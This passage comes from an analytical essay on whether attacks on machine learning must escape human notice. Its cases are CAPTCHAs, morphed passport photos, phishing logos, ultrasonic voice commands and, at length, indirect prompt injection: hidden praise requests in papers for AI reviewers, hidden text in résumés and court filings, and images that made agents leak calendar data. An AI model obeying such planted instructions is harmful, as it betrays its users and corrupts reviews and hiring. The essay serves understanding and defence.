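Such noise would probably not stop a current bot. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that noise made for one model often fails against another, and that models with better vision can easily overcome it. The networks that DeepCAPTCHA fooled were also poor by today's standards, misidentifying around 40% of ordinary photographs.

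Unlike an artist who cloaks a painting, a CAPTCHA designer can change the method tomorrow without worrying about yesterday's pictures, because a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. Osadchy and colleagues tested this by retraining a network on DeepCAPTCHA's altered photographs five times. The network got slightly better at the old photographs, but new ones made to fool the retrained network did so every time. However, the designer had full access to that network, whereas a bot's owner can use a private model the designer has never seen and choose it after seeing how the CAPTCHA works.

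### Why keep the noise faint?

Fainter noise makes the test less annoying. Suppose it raised a person's chance of passing one DeepCAPTCHA challenge from 86.67% to 95%. The chance of passing two in a row would then rise from 75% to 90%, so far fewer real visitors would have to try again. The designer therefore has to keep the images clear enough for people, and weigh that against how well the noise stops bots.

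Existing CAPTCHAs could be much better. When Ding and colleagues tested 23 people, only 30.43% passed an image CAPTCHA on the first attempt, and only 21.73% passed one that required reasoning. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA users, concludes that websites should stop using reCAPTCHAv2 and similar tests.

Clearer pictures should also help people with poor eyesight, but blind visitors need a test they can hear. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that people passed Google's audio test on the first attempt only 23.33% of the time, while AI solvers passed it 70% to 96.67% of the time. People always passed the paper's own test, which uses audio illusions, on the first attempt. Listeners can tolerate odd sounds as long as they can answer the question.

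### Pictures that people see and models miss

Ding and colleagues designed a CAPTCHA in which people have to notice something the bot misses. An image generator blends a simple word or a familiar object into an unrelated scene, so that a forest, for example, also forms the shape of the Eiffel Tower. The designer makes 50 versions and keeps the one with the lowest measured similarity to the original word or object. Visitors then choose among four descriptions, one of which names the hidden content. The other three describe only the scene, and some are elaborate because models tend to favour long descriptions.

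GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the answers meant to trap them for all 30 pictures, while 20 of 23 people passed on the first attempt. Most of those who failed had recognised a television character but didn't know its name. The models' score of zero makes the test look stronger than it is, because a bot that ignored the picture and guessed would be right a quarter of the time, and one that knew about the trap could avoid the long descriptions.

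Bots can also process the picture before trying to read it, for example by shrinking it. This has a similar effect to squinting or stepping back, which often helps people see such illusions. *SemVink* (2025) found that models recognised at most 5.36% of hidden words and objects at full size, but 91–100% after the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels across.

Shrinking has worked less well in later tests. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 pictures with hidden text from a company's moderation system. People had used the pictures to get web addresses, contact details and slogans past the software. This works only if viewers notice the text. The scores below measure how closely each reader's answer matched the hidden text, with 100 as a perfect match.

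| Reader | Original picture | Picture shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 66.9 |
| Small model trained for the task | 88.6 | 76.1 |

Leading general-purpose models therefore still miss most of this text, and shrinking the picture makes two of them worse. But a bot's owner doesn't have to rely on them. Peng and colleagues trained their own model, with only 9 billion parameters, to imitate a copy of itself that was given both a shrunken picture and the correct answer. Afterwards, the model could read the original picture without either.

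Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, instead trained a very small network to recover the hidden shape, which a general-purpose model then names. They tested it on pictures from a generator similar to the one Ding and colleagues used. At the same nominal illusion strength, the general-purpose model read 0.7% of hidden words on its own and 75.1% with the recovered shapes. The extra step took about 7 milliseconds. The network did badly on pictures from some other generators, so a designer could gain some time by switching generators.

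Neither study tested IllusionCAPTCHA, but its pictures are probably easier for a bot because the bot only has to choose among four answers. An illusion may stop an attacker who just gives the picture to a chatbot, but it is unlikely to stop one who is willing to train a small model.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses movement, hiding letters, objects and human actions among moving dots so that a single frame reveals almost nothing. People chose the right answer out of six 99.6% of the time, while the best agent managed 16.8%, about the same as guessing. If a visitor had to pass three such tests in a row, nearly 99% of people would succeed, as would fewer than 0.5% of guessing bots. However, the agents were general-purpose models that viewed the page through screenshots, and a program written to track the dots might do much better. In the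 letter test, such a program could easily separate the letters from the background because they drift in opposite directions.

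## What if a human inspector or victim must be fooled as well?

A visitor solving a CAPTCHA will put up with noise in the picture, because reading it gets them into the website. A passport officer who finds something odd in a photograph will refuse the application and may call the police. Attacks on passports, bank customers, insurers and voice assistants can all involve a person who would object, so these attacks seem the most likely to need an invisible change. Whether they do depends on what that person can compare the altered input with, and on whether the person is trying to answer the same question as the machine.

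### One photograph for two people

Many countries let people supply their own passport photographs. A citizen can therefore apply with a morph, a picture blended from their own face and someone else's, and then give the passport to the other person. The passport is genuine, and the photograph looks enough like both people for either to travel on it.

The older blending methods work in three steps:

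1. Software marks matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. It shifts both faces so that each pair of points meets somewhere in between.
3. It mixes the colours of the two shifted pictures.

If a and b are the positions of a matching pair of points, or the colours at the same place after the shift, the morph uses

m = (1 − α)a + αb

where α is the second person's share. Researchers usually set α to 0.5. But Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police says that 30% of another person's features can be enough for a face recognition match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. A smaller share makes the photograph look more like the citizen who hands it in. Newer methods use image generators and can avoid the doubled outlines that simple blending leaves around the eyes and nostrils.

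The issuing officer can compare the photograph with the applicant, if the applicant comes in person, and a border guard later compares it with the traveller. Neither official has the two photographs that were blended. The morph therefore has to be non-suspicious, and it also has to look like both people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in Ngan and Grother (2025), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, that a morph works best when each person can plausibly claim that it shows them alone. An alert official will usually catch a blend of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot.

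An invisible change would not fool the border guard. Suppose the citizen submitted an ordinary photograph of themselves with faint noise that made software match it to the traveller. The issuing officer would see nothing wrong, but the border guard would see a photograph of somebody else. Like the guard at a checkpoint, the border guard checks the same thing as the machine, so the attacker has to change what the guard sees.

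Faint noise might get the traveller through an automated gate with no guard, but the noise needed would often be noticeable. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) used full knowledge of a face recognition model to alter photographs of celebrities so that the model took them for other celebrities. A slight change to a photograph of the writer Michael Crichton was enough for the model to take him for the actor A.J. Buckley, but a noticeable one was needed for the actor Boris Kodjoe. Differences in sex, skin colour and age all made impersonation harder. Li and colleagues wanted the noise to be faint so that bystanders would not become suspicious. But the experiment is weak evidence of what bystanders would notice at a door or a gate, because they would be looking at the person and not at a digital picture.

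### How often people and software spot a morph

People are poor at spotting morphed photographs. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested officials from more than 40 countries who check identity documents for a living. The researchers made morphs by blending photographs of two similar-looking people, touched them up by hand, and printed and scanned some of them as a passport office might. In one test, 469 officials saw each suspect photograph beside a trusted one, often from a real automated border gate. In the other, 410 officials saw only the suspect photograph. Accuracy is the average of the share of morphs and the share of genuine photographs that people judged correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

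| Group | With a trusted photograph | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in comparing faces | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Second-line document examiners | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Identity experts at embassies, police districts and similar offices | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Officials who handle passport and visa applications | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| All officials | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Students | 56.9% | – |

Individual scores with a trusted photograph ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%. Officials with more years of training in comparing faces did no better overall, but specialists who compare faces for a living did better. Printing and scanning the pictures made almost no difference.

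Even these figures may overstate the officials' ability to spot morphs. They knew they were looking for morphs, and in the test without a trusted photograph, two thirds of the pictures were morphs. At the 2022 conference where Løvåsdal presented the research, a questioner suggested that people would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the pictures were morphs (NIST, *Q and A Log Day3*, 2022).

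An official who is right 59% of the time, and makes both kinds of error equally often, wrongly flags about four in ten genuine photographs. A passport office cannot accuse that many honest applicants. Signal detection theory can estimate how many morphs the official would catch with a stricter cut-off. At equal error rates, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), so 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.45. If the same official flagged only 1% of genuine photographs, they would catch about 3% of the morphs. With a trusted photograph they would catch about 5%, and a specialist in comparing faces would catch about 13%. These are rough estimates from group averages, and the best individuals would do far better.

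A border guard usually has a different task, which is to judge whether the photograph shows the traveller. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports a study presented by the psychologist David Robertson, in which untrained people accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved their results by only 10%. If each guard independently accepted two thirds of morphs, a traveller using one would get past three guards in a row only 30% of the time. Automated gates reduce the number of guards a traveller must get past, and they don't stop a good morph. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that today's most accurate face recognition systems remain highly vulnerable to morphs.

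Software built to detect morphs does better than people if it has the right information. NIST reported in August 2025 that, when trained on images from the same morphing software, the best programs that examine a single photograph caught up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. Programs that also had a second, genuine photograph of the person caught between 72% and 90% of morphs across different morphing methods.

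Touching up the doubled outlines in a morph helps it get past officials, but getting past these programs is a separate problem. The programs mainly check whether two photographs show the same person, and half of the morph is still someone else's face however much it is retouched.

### Passports that officials have found

Criminals do use morphs. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) summarises a talk by Matjaž Torkar, a Slovenian police officer, about cases that apparently began in 2020. Several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates with morphed passports, and a Polish border guard caught one. The holders wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros. By November 2022, Slovenia had detected more than 40 cases.

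After the talk, Torkar said that police had confirmed all the pictures as morphs and identified the users and owners of the passports. The gang already had its customers and searched case by case for Slovenian citizens who looked like them. This search is the clearest sign that human and machine checks constrain these attackers, because if any two faces would do, the gang could have used the first citizen willing to sell. Fingerprints stored in two of the passports matched the real owner. The match did not convict anyone by itself, but it gave prosecutors evidence that retouching the face could not hide.

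In an earlier case, a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in person in 2018, as a protest, with a photograph that blended her own face equally with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. She received the passport and told Vice that "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point." Ngan and Grother note that people easily recognise a morph when they know both faces. The officials either knew neither face well enough or were not looking for a politician in an applicant's photograph.

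Nobody knows how common morphs are. Border inspectors around Europe have found more than 1,000 passports with morphed photos, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. The EU research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies. About half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. But in a later survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 people said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024. They may have counted the same incidents or included suspected ones. None of these numbers include morphs that worked, so we can't use them to judge how good a morph has to be.

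Attackers who expect no careful inspection make much less effort. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes attempts to fool the phone app that travellers use to apply for some visas. People photograph a picture on a monitor, cover its lips with a finger or add a digital moustache. The more sophisticated attempts seem to blend each traveller's features into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt, though the department cannot confirm that these are morphs. Staff review the riskier applications and samples of the rest, and anyone who saw several of these pictures together would probably notice the repeated shirt.

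### NIST's advice to passport offices and border guards

Ngan and Grother's guidance is mainly about when to trust detection software and what to do after it raises an alarm. An agency has to set the detection threshold according to how many morphs it expects and how many alarms its staff can investigate. In NIST's May 2026 update, a leading program with access to a second photograph caught about 72% of morphs and raised one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. If 100 of a million travellers had morphed passports, the program would catch 72 of them and stop about 10,000 honest people, or roughly 139 for every morph caught. Mei Ngan suggested that agencies might first run such software in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

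Staff's next step depends on what they can compare the suspect photograph with. For a first application, they may have only the photograph itself, which they can inspect for odd skin texture or traces of editing software in the file. For a renewal, they can retrieve the applicant's earlier photographs and check whether a face recognition system gives unusually low similarity scores when comparing them with the new one. At a border, they can take a new photograph of the traveller and look for a scar, mole or ear shape that differs, or check fingerprints if the passport contains them.

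None of these gives staff the starting photograph, and an honest person's face also changes. A passport photograph may be ten years old, and surgery, injury or a poor camera can also lower the similarity score. Because a guard expects an old photograph to look a little different from its owner, a fraudster can get away with some mismatch.

Ngan and Grother think the most effective defence is to take the photograph in front of a trusted official and send it straight to the passport agency, so that the applicant has no chance to alter the file. Germany has put photo machines for this purpose in about 5,500 locations. A country's own precautions don't protect it from morphs in foreign passports, so border guards will still have to look for them.

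### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to trick people into typing in their passwords. A morph has to change what the official sees, but a phishing page already deceives its victim without any perturbation. The attacker adds the perturbation to fool the detector, and it must not make the page less convincing to the victim.

Some detectors find the logo in a screenshot of the page, turn it into a list of features and compare these with the features of well-known brands' logos. If the logo matches a brand but the web address does not belong to that brand, the detector flags the page. An attacker can therefore escape detection by making the logo match no brand.

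Jehyun Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Logo-Based Phishing Website Detectors with Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a neural network to alter logos so that a detector is less able to recognise the brand. The altered logos evaded detectors up to 95% of the time. In user studies, people could not spot significant differences between the altered logos and the originals.

That is a stricter test than a phisher has to pass. The phisher only needs visitors to believe the page is real, and they compare it with a memory of the real page rather than seeing the two logos together. Companies also change their designs often enough that a slightly different one may not alarm them.

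In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Ying Yuan, Qingying Hao and colleagues tested whether phishing pages that evade detectors also fool people. They ran two user studies with 470 participants in total. They had altered some of the phishing pages to evade a research detector, and others were real pages that had got past a detector in commercial use. Most of the altered pages deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did.

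The exceptions show that pixel distance is a poor measure of this attacker's limits. People were significantly more likely to notice pages with added typing errors, which change very few pixels, but tended to overlook a replaced background, which can change most of the page. A wrong letter suggests a careless fraudster, while a new background could be a redesign. Participants who said they visited a brand's website more often were also worse at telling its real pages from fake ones, even though familiarity should make changes easier to notice. This was probably because they were overconfident.

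To avoid making the victim suspicious, a phisher must avoid changes that look like mistakes, but can still make some very large changes. A logo that nobody could distinguish from the original would also avoid suspicion, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that being limited to such logos would often be only a small handicap. But if a faint perturbation failed, a phisher without that limit could still try a new background.

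### Medical images and insurance claims

Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dishonest dermatologist who alters skin photographs so that an insurer will pay for surgery. The dermatologist has a better reason to prefer a faint change than an attacker at a border does, because a border guard can see that a photograph shows the wrong person, while the insurer's reviewer often can't tell that the machine has misjudged a borderline mole.

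In a 2019 follow-up in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson and colleagues argued that this would extend a familiar practice. Doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes that bring in more money, sometimes dishonestly. People who would never bill for an invented patient might still be willing to make a subtle change to a picture or a record.

A fraudster could instead submit a picture of another patient's cancer, without using machine learning. The insurer's check against earlier pictures prevents this only if the insurer has pictures of the same part of the patient's body. It may have none for a new patient with a new mole.

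The dermatologist could also take the easier option of photographing the right patient's mole from different angles or in different light. The 2019 article includes an example in which rotating a picture changed a model's diagnosis from benign to malignant, and a reviewer can't tell which way up the camera was. If a model misjudged one photograph in ten and its errors were independent, a dermatologist who took ten photographs would get at least one wrong verdict 65% of the time. The real figure would be lower because photographs of one mole tend to produce the same error, and the dermatologist would need some way to test the pictures before submitting one.

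Choosing a photograph is also easier to deny than altering one. An investigator who searched the clinic's computers might find the original of an altered picture, and two files that differ only by carefully calculated noise would be strong evidence of fraud. Ten photographs of the same mole would be less suspicious, because a conscientious doctor might take that many.

Nobody is publicly known to have used an adversarial perturbation to defraud a medical insurer. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a reviewer who was successfully fooled would have nothing to report. But the scheme depends on a payment rule that was hypothetical when Finlayson and colleagues described it. The medical example shows why a fraudster would want to avoid suspicion, but not that an invisible perturbation is the best way to do so.

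### Who is listening to the voice assistant?

The simplest way for an attacker to tell a smart speaker to unlock a door or buy something is to say the command aloud. Other ways of sending the command differ in what a person nearby would hear.

| Kind of sound | What a person hears | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in ordinary speech or music | A normal recording, perhaps with slight noise | Their memory of the recording, if they know it |
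| Command above the range of human hearing | Nothing | The room a moment earlier |
| Garbled command | A brief, odd noise | Nothing in particular |

Gilmer and colleagues discuss the first and the third. Nicholas Carlini and others had made garbled sounds that devices recognized as commands but people could not understand. Later work altered a clean recording so that it remained 99% similar to the original, but speech-recognition software transcribed it as something else. Those recordings worked when fed directly to the software, but not when played through a loudspeaker. *CommanderSong* (2018) describes songs with hidden commands that worked when played through the air.

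Commands above human hearing exploit a flaw in microphones. Guoming Zhang, Chen Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, varied the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a recorded command, m(t). If the tone has frequency f, the sound is

s(t) = [1 + m(t)] cos(2πft)

People can't hear it, because f is too high. But a microphone does not respond in exact proportion to the sound, and its output includes a small amount of s². Squaring s gives

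s² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² + terms at twice the tone's frequency

The device filters out the very high frequencies, leaving the command m(t). Siri, Alexa and other assistants carried out such commands. In the original tests, the loudspeaker had to be within two metres of the device, so the attacker needed to be nearby or to have left equipment there.

This attack comes closer to being truly indistinguishable than any morph or phishing page, because someone in the room has just heard the room without the attack and hears no difference when it starts. The ultrasound can be very loud, so it is not the small change that most defences assume. People don't notice it because the human ear can't hear ultrasound, and a microphone designed to ignore ultrasound would stop the attack without any change to the speech-recognition model.

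Gilmer and colleagues point out that hiding a command to a voice assistant helps the attacker only if someone who might become suspicious is there to hear it and the assistant does not answer aloud. If the house is empty, the attacker can use a garbled noise or an ordinary voice. If the assistant announces that it has unlocked the front door, hiding the command achieves little.

If the owner is in the kitchen and the device doesn't reply aloud, a garbled noise might bring the owner over to look, but it might also pass for a fault or a sound from the television. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a nearly perfect copy of a clean recording would be than a short burst of nonsense, and say that the answer depends on the surroundings. The attacker can also compose a harmless-sounding recording from scratch, so even a careful listener would have no original to compare it with.

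How long the attacker must go unnoticed depends on the goal. An owner who notices a strange purchase can cancel it that evening, so the attacker would want to stay unnoticed until the goods had arrived, and the owner could still see the receipt even if the command was hidden. A burglar waiting outside needs only seconds once the door unlocks, so he might accept a noise that puzzled the owner for half a minute. A company that put a hidden command in a television advertisement could not accept such a noise, because thousands of people would hear it and know whose advertisement it was.

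## Must instructions hidden for AI systems escape human notice?

A voice assistant and its owner hear the same sounds, but an attacker may want only the assistant to recognize a command in them. People and AI systems now share documents in a similar way. A scientist may ask a chatbot about a manuscript they have agreed to review, or a recruiter may have software rank applications before reading the best ones. Whoever wrote the document can plant instructions in it for the AI, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the document together and can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary content.

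In 2018, hardly any software would have acted on a sentence in a document. An AI may also read text that a person can't see, because software often reads the text stored in a file rather than the page displayed on screen. The stored text can include white letters on a white background or tiny type. In *prompt injection*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Moody quote the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel's warning that one side in a lawsuit might "deliver guidance to the court's tool that the judge never sees".

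### Messages to AI reviewers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers for any AI that helped with the review. Nikkei had found 17 such papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Japan Times. All were on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 papers. Nature also found 18, by authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine. These counts probably cover mostly the same papers.

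Ten of Lin's 18 papers told the AI to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as minor formatting problems. A review with a few mild criticisms looks more natural than one with none, so these instructions may also have made people who read only the review less suspicious.

The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide an instruction during review and remove it before posting the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a possible example. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a graph of the same colour. It contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The text box is not in the journal's version of the paper.

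It is unclear how much these instructions achieved. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of them on a model, which still listed weaknesses and would have given high scores even without them. Lin found that they made no difference when the user asked for a critical review, but also cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

### How authors, conferences and publishers responded

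One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the instruction as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Lin answers that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the AI to review a different paper. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that would benefit their authors.

In a July 2025 addition to its *Publication Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called hiding such instructions in papers misconduct. ICML had forbidden reviewers to use AI to write their reviews, but it did not accept this as an excuse, since an author who offers a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer is not allowed to take it. The organisers found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. They reported the authors but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

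Taylor & Francis went further in November 2026 and retracted an article in a biomechanics journal for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The article contained phrases such as "avoid mentioning any negative aspects", Jones (2026) reports in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) adds that the authors admitted putting an instruction into a revised manuscript in white, one-point type. A journal usually replaces the authors' formatting with its own, which may have made the instruction visible.

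South Korean guidelines now ban hidden prompts as well, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) notes.

### Conference organisers hide instructions too

In 2026 the organisers of ICML hid instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the instruction in each manuscript was for any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, and a person checked every match. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

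They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They also rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

A reviewer who noticed the instruction could easily remove it or edit the phrases out of the review. But the method caught hundreds of people even though it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The instruction only had to go unnoticed by reviewers who pasted in an AI's answer without much thought.

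Honest reviewers could also be a problem if they noticed the hidden instructions. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planted similar instructions later that year. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), computer scientist Sören Auer said he sometimes converts manuscripts into Word documents, which makes some of the hidden text visible. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but changed his mind after finding another in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers. Auer's initial reaction is direct evidence that an author risks rejection if a reviewer sees such a message.

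### Job applications and lawsuits

Job applicants have been hiding text for longer than researchers have. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, some dating back to 2019. Their software flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening.

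More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden skills, experience or phrases copied from job advertisements, rather than instructions. These additions can influence even a simple keyword search. The rest used plain commands such as "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found none of the unnatural-looking strings that researchers calculate to exploit a particular model.

In one of the two collections of résumés, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more afraid of getting caught. They did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

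The 1% figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of the résumés their software flags are real cases, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 résumés that neither detection method had flagged and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out that the software missed manipulation in up to about 3% of résumés. The true share could therefore be several times higher.

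ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, reports finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur. The company's head of AI told The Independent that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup may receive different kinds of applications, or it may also count harmless hidden text, like the decorative text and watermark fragments among Zhang and colleagues' false alarms.

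A recruiter can find hidden text by accident. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, saw a line telling ChatGPT to call a candidate "exceptionally well-qualified" only because he had turned all the text in the résumé black.

Courts can impose heavier penalties than recruiters can. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes two Brazilian lawyers who used white text to tell a court's AI not to challenge their petition. The court found the text and fined them. The threat of punishment does not deter everyone. Masnick and Moody's site reported in August 2026 on a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid more instructions after earlier ones were discovered.

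### Pictures that carry instructions

An attacker can also put instructions into a picture or recording. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the victim finds an altered picture or recording and asks a chatbot about it. The researchers made two open-source chatbots produce a message chosen by the attacker or follow the attacker's instruction later in the conversation. The chatbots could still answer questions about the picture, so the victim might not realise anything was wrong.

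Bagdasaryan and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change and "did not aim for stealthiness". Some changes looked like ordinary flaws from image processing. When the attack was meant to influence the rest of the conversation, the chatbot's first reply contained the planted instruction, so the user could have seen it there even if the picture had looked perfect.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) limited how much they changed the pictures they used to attack AI agents. These agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. Altered pictures in a desktop background or a social media post made them take harmful actions, even when the user had asked for something innocent. The researchers needed full access to the model to make the pictures. They say the pictures look harmless to people, but they also cite attacks that succeeded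 with obvious pop-ups or plain written instructions. They say they avoided text partly because filters are getting better at blocking it, which is a reason to hide the instruction from software.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after an AI service shrinks them. In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which was set to act without asking for confirmation, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant and several other products. Trail of Bits recommends showing users exactly what the model receives and requiring their approval for sensitive actions.

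### Who would act on a visible instruction?

The four questions give different answers depending on whether anyone is reading along with the AI.

| Planted material | Does a person see it before it pays off? | Would they act because of it? | Could they notice it if it were visible? | Is there an easier route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for praise in a manuscript | Usually | Yes, by rejecting the paper | Yes | Possibly, persuasive rewording |
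| False or copied keywords in a résumé | Often, once software has made a shortlist | Yes, if they recognise the trick | Often | Sometimes, listing real skills openly |
| Conference organisers' trap | Yes | Yes, by removing it or blaming the authors | Yes | No obvious one |
| Picture that a user gives to a chatbot | Yes | Yes, by not using it | If it shows text or looks odd | Sometimes, a different picture |
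| Web page that an agent visits unwatched | No | No | No | Yes, plain text |

A reviewer who leaves the whole job to an AI would miss even an instruction in large black letters. But a paper usually has several readers, and the author has to hide the instruction from all of them. Suppose there are four, and each has an independent 30% chance of not reading the paper. The chance that nobody would see a visible instruction is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The author therefore needs to hide the instruction, but this doesn't limit the attack if the AI reads white text as easily as black.

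*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) shows that authors can raise AI review scores without hidden instructions, by rewording a paper's abstract and leaving the science unchanged. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had originally suggested rejection. It raised one model's acceptance rating by 1.31 points out of 10 and another's by 0.88. Anyone can see the new wording, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so the author runs much less risk of punishment. An explicit demand for praise might have a bigger effect, but the author would have to hide it.

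Human readers may also become less important. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than high-quality human ones on every measure they devised. They also note that the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. If a conference relied on AI alone, a hidden instruction would no longer have to escape human reviewers' notice, though an author might still want to remove it before publication.

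An attacker doesn't need to hide instructions from an agent's owner if the agent works unwatched. If the agent reads a web page and sends away private data while its owner is at lunch, a visible sentence on the page works as well as an invisible one. The owner may find the sentence in a log later, but the data will already be gone. The attacker might still have to hide the sentence from other people, such as the moderators of a forum where it appears, though there may be nobody to hide it from on the attacker's own website.

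### Is hidden text a small change?

In the standard problem, the person and the model both receive x + δ, so a limit on δ controls what each of them gets. A document with hidden text has two forms. If d is the original document and d′ the altered one, then

what the person sees: page(d′) = page(d)

what the model receives: text(d′) = text(d) + the hidden instruction

Adding white text to a white background changes no visible pixels, so any pixel distance between the original page and the altered one is zero. A defence that guarantees the same answer for small pixel changes gives no protection, because the change is in the text that the model reads. The altered page is also harder to tell from the original than most altered photographs are, at least until someone selects the text, searches for it or changes its colour.

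Limiting the size of changes to the text would not help much. Ten hidden words add only about 0.1% to the length of an 8,000-word paper, but ten honest words can rightly change a reviewer's verdict, for example when the authors admit in them that they lost half their data. An AI reviewer that ignored every ten-word addition would therefore be useless. A wider perturbation budget had the same problem with the handwritten digits.

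Lin suggests a better defence, which is to compare the text stored in a file with the text that software can recognise in a picture of the page. Zhang and colleagues built a similar detector for résumés, and estimate that 92.7% of those it flags are real cases. It takes about 25 seconds per résumé, while their faster method, which looks for suspicious colours, sizes and positions, takes just over one second.

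General-purpose detectors that examined only the words did badly. In a test where 1% of résumés contained hidden text, one detector found 7% of them. Another found 87%, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text. A hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one, so the best evidence of manipulation is that someone hid it. Hiding text from people therefore makes the attack easier to detect for software that checks for hidden text, and the need to escape human notice becomes a real constraint on the attacker.

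An AI system could instead read only a picture of the page. White text on a white background would then be invisible to the model too, but the model might still read very small or faint text that people overlook. The attacker would again be making small changes to a picture, as Aichberger and colleagues did. Defences against small changes might help against such text, but they would not stop an agent that no one is watching from obeying a sentence in large black letters.

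## What do records of real attacks show?

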